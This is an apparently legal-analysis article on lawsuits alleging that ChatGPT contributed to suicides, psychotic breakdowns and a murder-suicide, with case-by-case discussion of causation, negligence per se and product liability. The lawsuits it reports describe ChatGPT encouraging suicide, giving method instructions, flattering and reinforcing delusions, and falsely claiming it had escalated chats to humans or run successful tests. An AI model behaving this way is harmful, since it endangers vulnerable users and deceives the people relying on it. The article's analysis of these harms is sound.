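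He finished his master's degree in May 2025 but had not applied for jobs, and he was hiding this from his family. On 31 May he began a conversation with ChatGPT that lasted more than a month. He described panicking when his mother phoned about openings at his uncle's company. ChatGPT attributed the panic to his upbringing, to "the old tone, the judgment, the eggshells". His parents say nothing in his chats had suggested trouble at home, and they quote affectionate messages he had sent them. In July he wrote that he was using AI apps from 11 a.m. until 3 a.m.

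He spent his last hours in his car, exchanging messages with ChatGPT. CNN's Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera, in *‘You’re not rushing. You’re just ready’*, quote it telling him "I'm with you, brother. All the way." According to his lawyers' summary, Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, ChatGPT repeatedly asked whether it was time yet. At about four in the morning he indicated that it was. ChatGPT's reply ended by telling him that he "did good", as quoted in a University of Minnesota law journal's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

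These messages are the strongest evidence in the five suits. OpenAI argued that Adam Raine bypassed its safeguards, but it would find it hard to argue the same about Shamblin, because the quoted replies make sense only as answers to a man who was about to die. OpenAI's rules at the time required ChatGPT to give crisis resources and forbade it to encourage self-harm, so the company will have difficulty defending the replies and is more likely to dispute that they caused Shamblin's death.

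The earlier conversations also support the claim of defective design. A plaintiff's expert usually has to imagine a safer alternative, but the Shamblins can point to a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI had already sold, which directed their son towards a therapist.

The comparison has weaknesses, though. The tone was already casual in January 2024, four months before OpenAI released GPT-4o, and some of the later slang may have mirrored his own. He was also much less ill then, so the older model never had to respond to him in a crisis. A fairer test would give the older model his messages from 2025 and compare its answers.

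His parents also claim he would never have started using ChatGPT if OpenAI had warned him of the danger. He started seven months before GPT-4o came out, so a warning about that model could at most have persuaded him to stop. The warning might also have helped the doctor who saw him in December 2024. His parents say the doctors could not respond to a harm they did not know about.

OpenAI can argue that his difficulties had other causes. In August 2023, before his first recorded chat, he told his parents that he had considered suicide in high school. They also say he spent unhealthy amounts of time on AI products "like, and including, ChatGPT", so OpenAI may ask how much of that time he spent on other companies' chatbots. The plaintiffs' lawyers expect the company to raise the same defences in every suit, so its answer to the Raines is the best guide to how it will defend this one.

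OpenAI's defence based on its terms of use is stronger against the Shamblins than against the Raines, because Zane was an adult and his estate cannot withdraw from the terms on the ground of age. His parents argue instead that the terms are unconscionable, meaning too unfair for a court to enforce. They add that they never agreed to any terms themselves, which matters because the wrongful-death claim is theirs, not their son's.

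### Lacey: a second minor

Amaurie Lacey died less than two months after Adam Raine. His father's lawyers allege in Tech Justice Law's *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* that he formed an intense relationship with ChatGPT and withdrew from other people and activities. They allege that after some weeks it gave him explicit instructions for ending his life, and that he followed them.

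The death of a second teenager, Amaurie, makes it harder for OpenAI to attribute Adam's death to one user's unusual behaviour. The lawyers do not say that Amaurie used a fictional pretext or otherwise got around the safeguards. If the full chats confirm that he asked directly and ChatGPT answered, OpenAI cannot blame him for bypassing its protections. It could still object that he was under 18 and needed a parent's permission, but that defence is no stronger here than against the Raines.

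Two deaths are weak evidence of how often ChatGPT fails in this way. OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, which could help its defense under the risk-benefit test. But blocking instructions for suicide would have barely affected ordinary users, so even a rare danger could make the design defective.

### Enneking: a promise that someone would come

According to Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, Joshua Enneking's mother alleges that ChatGPT told her son the conversation would be escalated so that the police could intervene if he described imminent plans for suicide. On the day he died, he spent hours giving it those details, but nobody came. Her lawyers say that OpenAI had no system for a person to review such conversations, and they read his messages as a cry for help. They also allege that ChatGPT gave him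 detailed instructions for his plan over the preceding months.

OpenAI later wrote, in its blog post of 26 August 2025, that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The policy is defensible, because people may stop confiding in a chatbot that could send police to their door. But that does not justify telling a suicidal man the opposite. If he believed the promise, he may have waited for help instead of seeking it from someone else.

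The Shamblins similarly allege that ChatGPT falsely said it was handing the conversation to a human, according to *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), an outline of their claims by the law firm McGuireWoods. If both accounts are accurate, the fault was probably in the model rather than in a single exchange.

This fault would also be relatively easy to prove as a design defect. Training a model not to promise a rescue that it cannot arrange avoids the objections OpenAI can raise to other safeguards. The company can argue that automatically ending conversations would abandon people in distress, or that monitoring them would invade their privacy. Karen Enneking will still have to show that her son relied on the promise, and the messages from his last day should be the best evidence of that.

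### Fox: delusion before death

Joe Ceccanti was one of ChatGPT's earliest users and had no trouble with it at first. His wife's lawyers say in Tech Justice Law's *Fox v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* that this changed when GPT-4o arrived. He came to believe that he had "broken math and physics", and his conversations turned to AI deities. Eventually he and ChatGPT were writing in a mixture of symbols, gibberish and poetry.

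His wife urged him to stop. The lawyers say that when he tried, he suffered withdrawal symptoms and a breakdown in which he did not recognise her or himself. Doctors committed him to hospital and later released him. After another crisis, a behavioural health centre took him in and released him within hours, and he then died by suicide.

The lawyers' petition attributes all the deaths, including Adam Raine's, to harms "such as AI-related delusional disorder". Ceccanti's is the only case in which they describe a delusion in any detail. A rule against discussing suicide would have done little to protect him. His wife's case depends on showing that GPT-4o encouraged false beliefs over a long period, so the model's sycophancy matters more in her suit than in the others.

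Causation is harder to prove here than in the other four suits. The lawyers do not describe ChatGPT discussing suicide with Ceccanti, and he had tried to stop using it before he broke down. OpenAI could argue that the people who treated and released him were responsible for his death. Fox would answer that he needed treatment only because of ChatGPT. A defendant can remain liable when someone else later fails to prevent the harm, but Fox will need medical experts to connect the conversations to Ceccanti's delusions and the delusions to his death.

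### Gray: a death after OpenAI's changes

Austin Gordon began using ChatGPT in early 2023. Courthouse News' *Mother says ChatGPT used son's favorite book to encourage his suicide* reports that he was recovering from the end of a long relationship and had a therapist and medication. (The article mistakenly gives him his mother's surname.) His mother alleges that by late 2024 he depended on ChatGPT emotionally. He called it Juniper, and it called him Seeker. When he told it that he loved it, it replied that it loved him too.

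Stephanie Gray says that in October 2025 ChatGPT reinterpreted his favourite childhood book, *Goodnight Moon*, as a comforting account of death. She says it encouraged him towards suicide even though he had told it he did not want to die. He was found dead on 2 November with a copy of the book beside him. CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* quotes her description of ChatGPT changing from a resource into a confidante and then an "unlicensed therapist".

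The Raines had sued more than two months earlier, and OpenAI had since introduced parental controls. It had also made GPT-5 the default model in August. But Gordon could still use GPT-4o, and parental controls could not help him because he was 40.

These dates help Gordon's mother, Gray, show what OpenAI knew. The other four families must show that the company knew, or should have known, of the danger in the spring or summer of 2025. By the time Gordon died, OpenAI had received a detailed complaint about a very similar death. Gray can also use OpenAI's safety changes more freely than the Raines can. California generally bars plaintiffs from proving negligence with precautions taken after an injury, but OpenAI made these changes while Gordon was still alive.

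OpenAI can use the same changes to argue that it was taking the problem seriously, which would count against punitive damages. It called the death a "very tragic situation" and said it was reviewing the case, according to Particle News' *OpenAI and Sam Altman sued*. It also said that it works with mental health clinicians and trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and calm conversations down.

Gordon knew about Adam Raine's death and worried that ChatGPT was manipulating him too, Courthouse News reports. OpenAI may argue that he understood the danger and that another warning would have made no difference. Gray may answer that her son had become too dependent on ChatGPT for that knowledge to protect him, and that a warning was never an adequate substitute for a safer design. Besides damages, she wants a court to make ChatGPT end conversations about suicide automatically and alert a user's emergency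 contacts.

### Negligence per se and the criminal statutes

In an ordinary negligence claim, the jury decides what a reasonable company would have done. Under **negligence per se**, a plaintiff can take that standard from a statute instead. If a driver runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian does not need to persuade a jury that careful drivers stop at red lights.

California's version creates a presumption of negligence if the plaintiff shows that the defendant broke a law and that this caused the injury. The law must also have been meant to prevent that kind of injury and to protect people like the victim. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done. The plaintiff does not need a criminal conviction and only has to prove, under the civil standard, that the violation more likely than not occurred.

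According to the petition, the plaintiffs in all four November death suits rely on section 401(a) of the Penal Code, which makes it a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage another person's suicide. Tech Justice Law's own list omits this claim for Fox, the case whose facts support it least. The Shamblins also rely on section 192(b), which covers involuntary manslaughter. Courthouse News reports that Gray made both claims in January, so five of the suits now use section 401(a) and two use section 192(b).

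The law against aiding suicide clearly exists to protect suicidal people, but it covers only those who act "deliberately". ChatGPT is not a person and cannot commit a crime, so the plaintiffs must show that OpenAI acted deliberately. Its staff deliberately gave ChatGPT a memory and a humanlike manner, and told it to stay in conversations about self-harm, but it is much harder to show that any of them meant to encourage a suicide.

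California's courts have also read the law narrowly. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the parents of a 19-year-old who killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records sued the singer and his record company. The Court of Appeal rejected their claim, holding that the law required direct and intentional participation in a particular suicide and that publishing a song did not meet that standard.

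The plaintiffs can distinguish that case. Osbourne sang the same words to every listener, whereas ChatGPT answered Zane Shamblin individually for hours while he described what he was about to do. If an OpenAI employee had typed those replies, a prosecutor would have a serious case. It is unsettled whether the law should treat the software's words as the company's own. But the more the plaintiffs present ChatGPT's replies as advice from OpenAI, the easier it becomes for OpenAI to argue that they are suing over speech and not over a defective product. They can plead both theories, but may eventually have to choose which to emphasise.

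Manslaughter avoids the problem of intent. Section 192(b) covers a death caused by a lawful act done "without due caution and circumspection", which better describes a rushed product launch. But it requires more than ordinary carelessness. The conduct must be criminally negligent, meaning that it is reckless and creates a high risk of death. A family who could prove that would already have proved ordinary negligence, so the statute hardly makes a negligence claim easier to win. The evidence would help more with a claim for punitive damages. OpenAI can also argue that a suicide is not a killing by someone else, and that California made encouraging suicide a separate crime for that reason.

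All five people who died lived outside California. The plaintiffs have a good argument for applying California law because OpenAI designed ChatGPT in San Francisco. But the company may reply that the criminal law of Texas or Georgia should govern a death in that state.

### The mission in the five suits

The Shamblins repeat, word for word, the Raines' charge that the nonprofit betrayed its safety mission, probably because some of their lawyers had worked on that case. They add that the purpose of the Model Spec should have been to prevent the defects they blame for their son's death. They use these passages to explain why they are suing the nonprofit, without quoting the mission statement or referring to the tax return.

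Tech Justice Law does not mention the mission in its summaries of Lacey, Enneking or Fox. In Lacey and Enneking, it alleges that OpenAI's strategy was to release powerful products and learn from what happened. In Fox, it also alleges that the company deliberately weakened its self-harm protections. Courthouse News reports no allegation about the mission in Gray either, only an allegation that OpenAI loosened ChatGPT's restrictions to gain an advantage over competitors. The plaintiffs can make these accusations without proving that OpenAI ever promised to put safety first.

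## Four suits by users who say ChatGPT made them delusional

Three of the people who sued OpenAI on 6 November 2025, Allan Brooks, Jacob Irwin and Hannah Madden, sued over their own breakdowns. They say that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, led them into false beliefs and that they suffered serious harm by acting on them. Darian DeCruise, a student at Morehouse College in Georgia, filed a similar suit in San Diego in January 2026.

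| Plaintiff | Earlier use of ChatGPT | Belief, and when the trouble began | Harm alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allan Brooks, 48, Ontario | Emails and recipes, from 2023 | That he had discovered a new mathematics; May 2025 | Damage to his career, reputation, finances and relationships |
| Jacob Irwin, 30, Wisconsin | Coding and research, from 2023 | That he had found a way to travel faster than light; April 2025 | 63 days in hospital, loss of his home |
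| Hannah Madden, 32 | Work tasks, from 2024 | That she was not human and her friends were not real; June 2025 | Loss of her job, debt, involuntary commitment |
| Darian DeCruise, college student | Athletic coaching and scripture, from 2023 | That he was a prophet; April 2025 | Psychosis, a hospital stay, a bipolar diagnosis |

The three November plaintiffs say they had no history of mental illness, according to California Insider's *Suicides and Delusions*. OpenAI called the November cases "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings, Fortune (2025) reported. A spokesperson also pointed to ChatGPT's training in responding to users in distress, as OpenAI later did in the Gray case, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Ontario recruiter sues OpenAI, alleging unsafe product design*.

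### Brooks: three weeks of a new mathematics

Brooks, who founded a recruiting business, says in his amended complaint that in May 2025 he asked ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms and got a correct answer. The conversation moved on to number theory and physics. When he said that current methods seemed like "a 2D approach to a 4D world", ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful".

Brooks came to think that numbers can "emerge" over time rather than being fixed. ChatGPT named the theory "chronoarithmics" and told him it might offer "an entirely new layer of math". Within a week it also recommended a paid subscription, saying it would let them work "almost like lab partners", and he bought one.

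Brooks kept asking for proof. ChatGPT said it had run simulations that worked, then told him the theory could break the encryption that protects payments and private messages. On 13 May he asked whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop. ChatGPT said no and cited the encryption keys he had supposedly cracked. Brooks says he asked for a reality check more than 50 times in four weeks and got reassurance every time.

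By his count, he spent over 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days, more than 14 hours a day. His work suffered and he forgot to eat. On 19 May he wrote that his brother thought he was experiencing some sort of mania. ChatGPT replied that he was neither manic nor delusional, and cited his requests for peer review and expert opinion as one reason.

ChatGPT urged him to warn others about the security risk and helped him draft the emails. He wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and other bodies. When nobody answered, ChatGPT told him that surveillance by a national security agency was "now probable".

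He stopped believing in his discoveries when he described them to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which put the chance that they were real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". By 24 May he was confronting ChatGPT, which at first defended the theory and then conceded that it had reinforced a false story. When he asked it to report itself to OpenAI, ChatGPT said that it had done so and that staff would review the conversation, but users cannot trigger such a review through the chatbot. Karen Enneking alleges that ChatGPT made a similar false promise to her son, so the two transcripts support each other on that fault.

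Brooks also emailed OpenAI's support desk and, after several attempts, got a reply from an agent saying that his experience "highlights a critical failure in the safeguards we aim to implement". This email is some of his best evidence because it came from the company, although the agent may not have investigated before writing it.

Gemini's answer doesn't prove that a safer design was available, because Gemini received a fresh summary without the three weeks of enthusiastic conversation that came before it. For *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (2025), Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of The New York Times had Gemini and Anthropic's Claude continue the original conversation, and both responded much as ChatGPT had. This weakens any argument that OpenAI fell behind its competitors and suggests that the length of the conversation was part of the problem. GPT-4o may still be defective,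 since a whole industry can sell a defective design.

### Irwin, Madden and DeCruise

Irwin, a cybersecurity professional on the autism spectrum, gives the fullest medical history in his amended complaint. He had used ChatGPT mostly for work until April 2025, when he began discussing quantum physics with it. By 18 May he was telling his mother about "ChronoDrive", his theory of faster-than-light travel. He sent 1,460 messages on 21 and 22 May, an average of about one every two minutes across both days. ChatGPT assured him his paper "holds up shockingly well". After he wrote that a talk with his mother had grounded him, it replied that she had looked at him as if he were still 12.

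Irwin's mother took him to an emergency room on 26 May, and the Mayo Clinic admitted him for mania and psychosis. He left within a day against medical advice. At home he squeezed his mother tightly around the neck, and on 28 May he went back into hospital, this time involuntarily. On 18 June a psychiatrist diagnosed "Brief Psychotic Disorder, likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions." Two more hospital stays followed that summer. Irwin puts the total at 63 days, although the stays he gives dates for add up to at most 57.

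That diagnosis is the strongest medical evidence in the four suits because it was made more than four months before Irwin sued. But the psychiatrist presumably relied on what Irwin and his family reported, and OpenAI will want to know what other explanations the doctor considered.

Madden was an account manager at a technology company. She began asking ChatGPT about spirituality in June 2025, and it eventually answered in the voices of divine beings, according to Creative Collaboration's *Lawsuits allege ChatGPT led to suicide, psychosis* (2025). Her lawyers allege in Tech Justice Law's *Madden v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* that ChatGPT pushed her to quit her job, overdraw her bank account and max out her credit cards by telling her that divine forces would wipe out the debt. When police came to her home, ChatGPT advised her to reject their help and offered to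 "visualize a protective field together". She left psychiatric care deep in debt.

DeCruise's account also has a religious theme. Ars Technica's *Lawsuit* (2026) reports that he had used ChatGPT for daily scripture passages and to work through past trauma. In April 2025 ChatGPT began telling him that he was meant for greatness and would come closer to God by following a numbered process it had created, which required him to give up other apps and cut himself off from people. Creative Collaboration quotes the suit's allegation that ChatGPT compared him to Harriet Tubman, Malcolm X and Jesus. He was taking pre-medical courses and says he had no history of mania. OECD's *Student Sues OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Triggers Psychosis* (2026) adds his allegation that ChatGPT never recommended medical help.

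### How flattery, memory and long conversations may reinforce one another

The plaintiffs blame several features of GPT-4o, but the harm they describe comes mainly from the way three of them work together.

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. A model trained this way is likely to praise a user's odd idea. It also generates each reply from the conversation so far, so its praise becomes input for the next reply. If a user asks after three weeks whether his theory is real, the model's input is already full of statements that it is. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that longer conversations also weaken its safeguards.

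A new conversation would normally clear much of this, but ChatGPT's memory feature carries it over. Irwin's saved memories recorded "the invention of ChronoDrive" as an achievement, alongside his weight loss and the end of a five-year relationship. When he returned to ChatGPT on 26 July, after weeks of psychiatric care, it greeted him as "you glorious maniac". OpenAI had released a stronger memory feature in April, the month his use and DeCruise's changed.

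Some measurements support Brooks's account. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, ran one of his conversations through OpenAI's own classifiers, programs that label messages by type. They flagged 83% of ChatGPT's more than 200 messages for excessive validation and 91% for telling Brooks how unusual he was. Adler noted that the rates varied between conversations. The figures would be more useful with a rate for ordinary chats, because a classifier that flags enthusiasm might also flag many harmless conversations.

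Both men also rely on ChatGPT's statements that it harmed them. Irwin attaches a document in which ChatGPT accepts "a direct role" in his distress and describes what OpenAI knew about the risks. This is poor evidence because ChatGPT has no special access to OpenAI's internal knowledge, and a model that agrees too readily with its users will also agree that it harmed them.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

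In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it had made the model "noticeably more sycophantic". Both complaints quote the company's explanation. During training, a model receives scores, called reward signals, that steer it towards some replies and away from others. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this weakened the main signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

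The episode helps the plaintiffs' failure-to-warn claims. OpenAI knew by the end of April that GPT-4o could become dangerously agreeable, before Brooks asked about pi. He says he saw no warning in the weeks that followed.

But the withdrawn update is unlikely to have caused his beliefs or Madden's, because both plaintiffs describe trouble that began after OpenAI removed it. They would have to show that the restored version was also too sycophantic, which would mean the defect went beyond one bad update.

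The dates also weaken the argument about the hurried launch in May 2024, which takes up several pages in both complaints. Tech Justice Law's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* links the change in ChatGPT's tone to the release of GPT-4o. Yet Brooks reports no trouble until a year after the release, and Irwin, a paying subscriber since March 2024, was still using ChatGPT as a work tool in March 2025. OpenAI's changes in spring 2025 seem a better explanation than gaps in its testing a year earlier.

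### Whether chatbots cause delusions or accompany them

OpenAI estimated on 27 October 2025 that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. Brooks's and Irwin's lawyers say the figure also covers acute suicidal thoughts, but OpenAI counted conversations about suicidal planning separately, at 0.15% of users, or more than a million people.

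The estimate shows the scale of the problem but not its cause. The World Health Organization estimates that roughly one person in 300 has schizophrenia, so OpenAI would find signs of psychosis among its users even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's mind. Data on whether the rate rose after OpenAI changed the memory feature in April would be more revealing, and the plaintiffs can ask for it when the two sides exchange evidence.

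The best experimental evidence concerns an effect milder than delusion. Both complaints credit "OpenAI's own research" with finding that flattery makes people surer they are right, but the words they quote come from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right, less willing to repair the relationship, and more trusting of the flattering model. This causal evidence supports the first step in the plaintiffs' account, but the participants were discussing ordinary quarrels, and the experiments did not measure delusions.

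*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), by Jared Moore and colleagues, comes closer to the plaintiffs' situation. It analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. These claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. That fits the alleged mechanism, but the study cannot show how often similar conversations end well, because everyone in it had already reported harm. It also cannot show whether the long conversations produced the delusions or the delusions kept people talking.

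Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark. *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness* reports 38 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, most commonly by reinforcing delusions. The number is probably too low, since clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots. All 38 were already psychiatric patients, whereas the plaintiffs say they had previously been well.

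Taken together, the research makes it plausible that a chatbot can strengthen and prolong a delusion, but it is still unclear whether a chatbot can start one in a healthy person. Brooks's and Irwin's lawyers partly acknowledge this, calling the phenomenon "under-researched". They try to fill the gap with papers on "aberrant salience", a tendency to attach great significance to neutral things, which psychiatrists link to psychosis. Most of these papers study psychosis in general and predate the long chatbot conversations at issue.

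### Why causation and damages are harder to prove

When someone dies shortly after a conversation about suicide, a jury can use the transcript to judge a short sequence of events. But a delusion develops over weeks, and its early symptoms can look like its causes. Someone entering a manic episode sleeps little, talks a lot and has grand ideas. Irwin's 1,460 messages in two days may have been a cause of his mania, a symptom of it, or both. If they were both, that would not defeat his claim as long as ChatGPT was a substantial factor.

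Irwin's own dates also make his case harder to prove. He says he had not used ChatGPT for about two months when he returned to it on 26 July, but he went back into hospital on 28 June and again on 25 July. OpenAI can argue that his illness did not depend on the chatbot, because it recurred twice while he wasn't using it. Irwin can answer that a psychosis may outlast its trigger. His diagnosis could also become a problem, because brief psychotic disorder by definition lasts less than a month. If a different illness caused his later relapses, he will need a doctor to explain how ChatGPT contributed to that illness.

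DeCruise faces a related objection. Bipolar disorder often first appears at college age, so his earlier good health does not rule out that he would have become ill anyway.

Brooks has the clearest case on causation. His belief arose in conversation with ChatGPT and began to collapse when another chatbot contradicted it. But a psychiatrist would normally call a belief delusional only if the person held on to it despite strong contrary evidence, and Brooks gave his up quickly. He alleges neither a diagnosis nor a hospital stay. He may therefore find it easier to prove that ChatGPT misled him than that it made him ill.

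California courts generally do not allow people to recover purely financial losses through negligence or strict product liability, so the plaintiffs must connect their lost income and debts to a personal injury. Madden's psychiatric commitment and Irwin's hospital records help them do that. OpenAI can ask a jury to reduce any award because Madden resigned and borrowed the money herself, or because Brooks sent the emails. The plaintiffs would answer that ChatGPT had impaired the judgment they needed to avoid those choices.

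These plaintiffs have an advantage over the bereaved families because they can testify about what they believed and why they trusted ChatGPT. Psychiatrists for both sides can also examine them, and OpenAI's experts will look for signs of earlier illness.

### Five claims and a copied complaint

Brooks, Irwin and Madden each bring five claims, the same ones the Raines bring apart from wrongful death and the survival action. The petition accompanying the Superior Court of California's coordination order lists wrongful death for Madden and Irwin. That must be a mistake, since both are alive and the petition lists only five death suits among its eight.

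Brooks's complaint contains stranger errors. The design claim attributes the "loss of her job and apartment" to GPT-4o, and the request for relief calls him "Allan Madden". His lawyers evidently adapted the text from Madden's suit. They can correct it, but for now the section that should connect the defect to Brooks's injury partly describes Madden's injury instead.

Brooks and Irwin want a court to make OpenAI notify emergency contacts when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or delusional beliefs. The requirement for delusional beliefs would be difficult to carry out, because OpenAI would have to distinguish a delusion from a novel, a religious conviction or an amateur's bad physics, and mistakes would expose private conversations to relatives. Under the risk-benefit test, the plaintiffs would do better to propose a narrower change. ChatGPT could have answered Brooks's direct questions honestly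 and not claimed to have run successful tests. By his count it had more than 50 chances to do so, and the change would not have disadvantaged ordinary users.

### The mission in the four suits

To explain why they are suing the nonprofit, Brooks and Irwin both repeat the Raines' charge that it betrayed its "core safety mission". Both also quote the promise to benefit "all of humanity". Their complaints are dated 6 November 2025, eleven days before Altman signed the tax return that dropped "safely", and neither complaint mentions a tax return.

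They go further than the Raines on the restructuring, arguing that OpenAI's December 2024 plan would end the nonprofit's oversight. In a footnote, Brooks's lawyers acknowledge the announcement of 28 October 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. Irwin's lawyers leave this out and write that OpenAI never disclosed the plan to the public, although the company had published it in a blog post.

Irwin adds a remark by Altman about the limits OpenAI's charter placed on making money: "we made this public so the public would hold us accountable to that." The remark is more useful to a plaintiff than the mission sentence because it presents the charter as a commitment that outsiders could rely on. But Irwin doesn't say he read the charter or that it influenced his decision to subscribe. Like the Raines' claim, his claim under the Unfair Competition Law rests on OpenAI's marketing and the alleged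 unlicensed practice of psychology.

Neither Tech Justice Law's summary of Madden's suit nor the press accounts of DeCruise's mention the mission. Madden's lawyers instead accuse OpenAI, as they also do in Lacey and Enneking, of releasing products to see what would happen.

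## Two suits over the killing of Suzanne Adams

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. For months, ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his belief that people were plotting against him, and by July it was allegedly telling him that his mother was spying on him. Her estate and his have each sued OpenAI, in different courts.

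Soelberg's delusions resemble those of Allan Brooks, Jacob Irwin and the others who sued over their own breakdowns. But Adams never used ChatGPT, and she died because of another person's crime. Her estate has to show that OpenAI is still liable for her death.

### What ChatGPT told Soelberg

*Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*, a statement by Hagens Berman, the law firm for Soelberg's estate, describes his life before 2018 as "normal, even idyllic." His mental health then declined. He divorced, moved in with his mother and showed signs of unsafe drinking. In early 2025 he began asking GPT-4o for advice, and he spent hundreds of hours with it.

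Soelberg posted hours of videos of himself scrolling through his conversations with ChatGPT, so part of the evidence is already public. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that ChatGPT told him he was not mentally ill and had been chosen for a divine purpose. Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT also described delivery drivers, police officers and friends as agents working against him. Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* also reports an allegation that ChatGPT listed more than ten attempts on his life and celebrated his escapes.

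Soelberg asked ChatGPT for a clinical evaluation. Hagens Berman quotes its imitation of a medical report, which rated his "Delusion Risk Score" as "near zero" and concluded, "He believes he is being watched. He is." The exchange is damaging to OpenAI because Soelberg himself had asked the right question. A rule against issuing psychiatric clearances would barely have affected ordinary users, so it is a good candidate for the safer design that his estate needs to propose.

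In July the conversations turned to his mother. 860 AM The Answer's *Murderer's estate blames talks with ChatGPT for his crime* reports that she was upset that he had switched off her printer, which blinked when he walked past. ChatGPT told him the printer was watching him through "passive motion detection and behavior mapping". When he claimed that she and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's air vents, ChatGPT treated this as part of an assassination plot, according to her estate.

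In the published chats, Soelberg does not discuss killing Adams or himself. Adams's estate says OpenAI has refused to provide the full history, and lawyers for Soelberg's estate were also seeking the conversations from the last days before the deaths. A threat against Adams in the unpublished chats would make it much easier to argue that OpenAI should have intervened. Without one, OpenAI can point out that most people with paranoid beliefs never attack anyone.

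OpenAI can contest causation by arguing that Soelberg's earlier illness would have led to violence without ChatGPT. His estate alleges that ChatGPT worsened that illness, so it does not have to prove that a chatbot can make a healthy person psychotic, the claim for which the research is weakest. The Danish psychiatric records offer some support for the estate's allegation.

OpenAI responded to the bank's suit much as it had to the November suits, without addressing the allegations. It added that it now sent sensitive conversations to safer models.

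### Two estates, two courts

| | First County Bank v. OpenAI | Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff | First County Bank, executor of Adams's estate | Emily Lyons, administrator of Soelberg's estate |
| Plaintiff's lawyers | Edelson PC, who also represent the Raines | Hagens Berman |
| Court and filing date | San Francisco Superior Court, 11 December 2025 | US District Court for the Northern District of California, 29 December 2025 |
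| Defendants | OpenAI entities, Altman, Microsoft, and 20 unnamed employees and investors | OpenAI entities, Altman, and 20 unnamed employees and investors |
| Main question | Did ChatGPT help cause Soelberg to kill his mother? | Did ChatGPT help cause his suicide? |

Both estates bring the same seven claims as the Raines and seek punitive damages and changes to ChatGPT. The bank's suit is one of the twelve in the California coordinated proceeding, which the bank opposed joining. That proceeding covers only state suits, so Lyons's case remains outside it.

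Only the bank sued Microsoft, although The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* states that the two suits have the same defendants. Edelson PC (2026) describes the bank's suit as the first wrongful-death case to link a chatbot to a homicide, and the first against a chatbot maker to name Microsoft. The bank alleges that Microsoft approved the 2024 release of GPT-4o "despite knowing safety testing had been truncated". Microsoft's large stake in OpenAI would not be enough to prove the bank's case, because shareholders are not normally liable for a company's products. The bank will need evidence that Microsoft took part in the decision to release GPT-4o.

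The two estates agree about what ChatGPT did, but Soelberg's responsibility poses a different problem for each. In the bank's suit, OpenAI can ask the jury to assign most of the fault to him. California juries may divide fault between a careless company and a violent criminal, and the company pays only its share of compensation for non-financial losses, such as the loss of a mother's companionship. Because Adams was 83, those losses may make up most of the award.

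Lyons has to ask a jury to compensate the estate of a man who killed his mother. California bars people convicted of a felony from recovering damages for negligence if their injury resulted from that felony. Soelberg died without a trial, so the rule's wording does not cover him, but OpenAI may still argue that his estate should not profit from his crime. Jurors may also struggle to see him as a victim, although the same delusions allegedly led to both deaths.

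### What OpenAI owed someone who never used ChatGPT

According to Daily Journal's *Estate sues OpenAI, Microsoft over alleged ChatGPT role in killing* (2025), the new question in the bank's suit is whether AI developers can be responsible for violence that other people commit. The answer may depend on which claim the court considers.

Strict product liability is the simpler route for the bank. If a defective heater starts a fire that spreads next door, the neighbour can sue the manufacturer, just as the owner can. The California Supreme Court established this in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a case about a car that swerved into oncoming traffic. The court reasoned that bystanders deserve even more protection than buyers because they have no chance to choose or inspect the product. The bank makes much the same point about Adams: "She had no ability to protect herself from a danger she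 could not see." OpenAI can't rely on its terms of use against this claim, since Adams never accepted them.

The bank must still show that ChatGPT is a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* warns that courts have usually regarded software as a service, but its main authority is a 1984 sales tax ruling about programs on punch cards, and that ruling offers little guidance on liability for a death.

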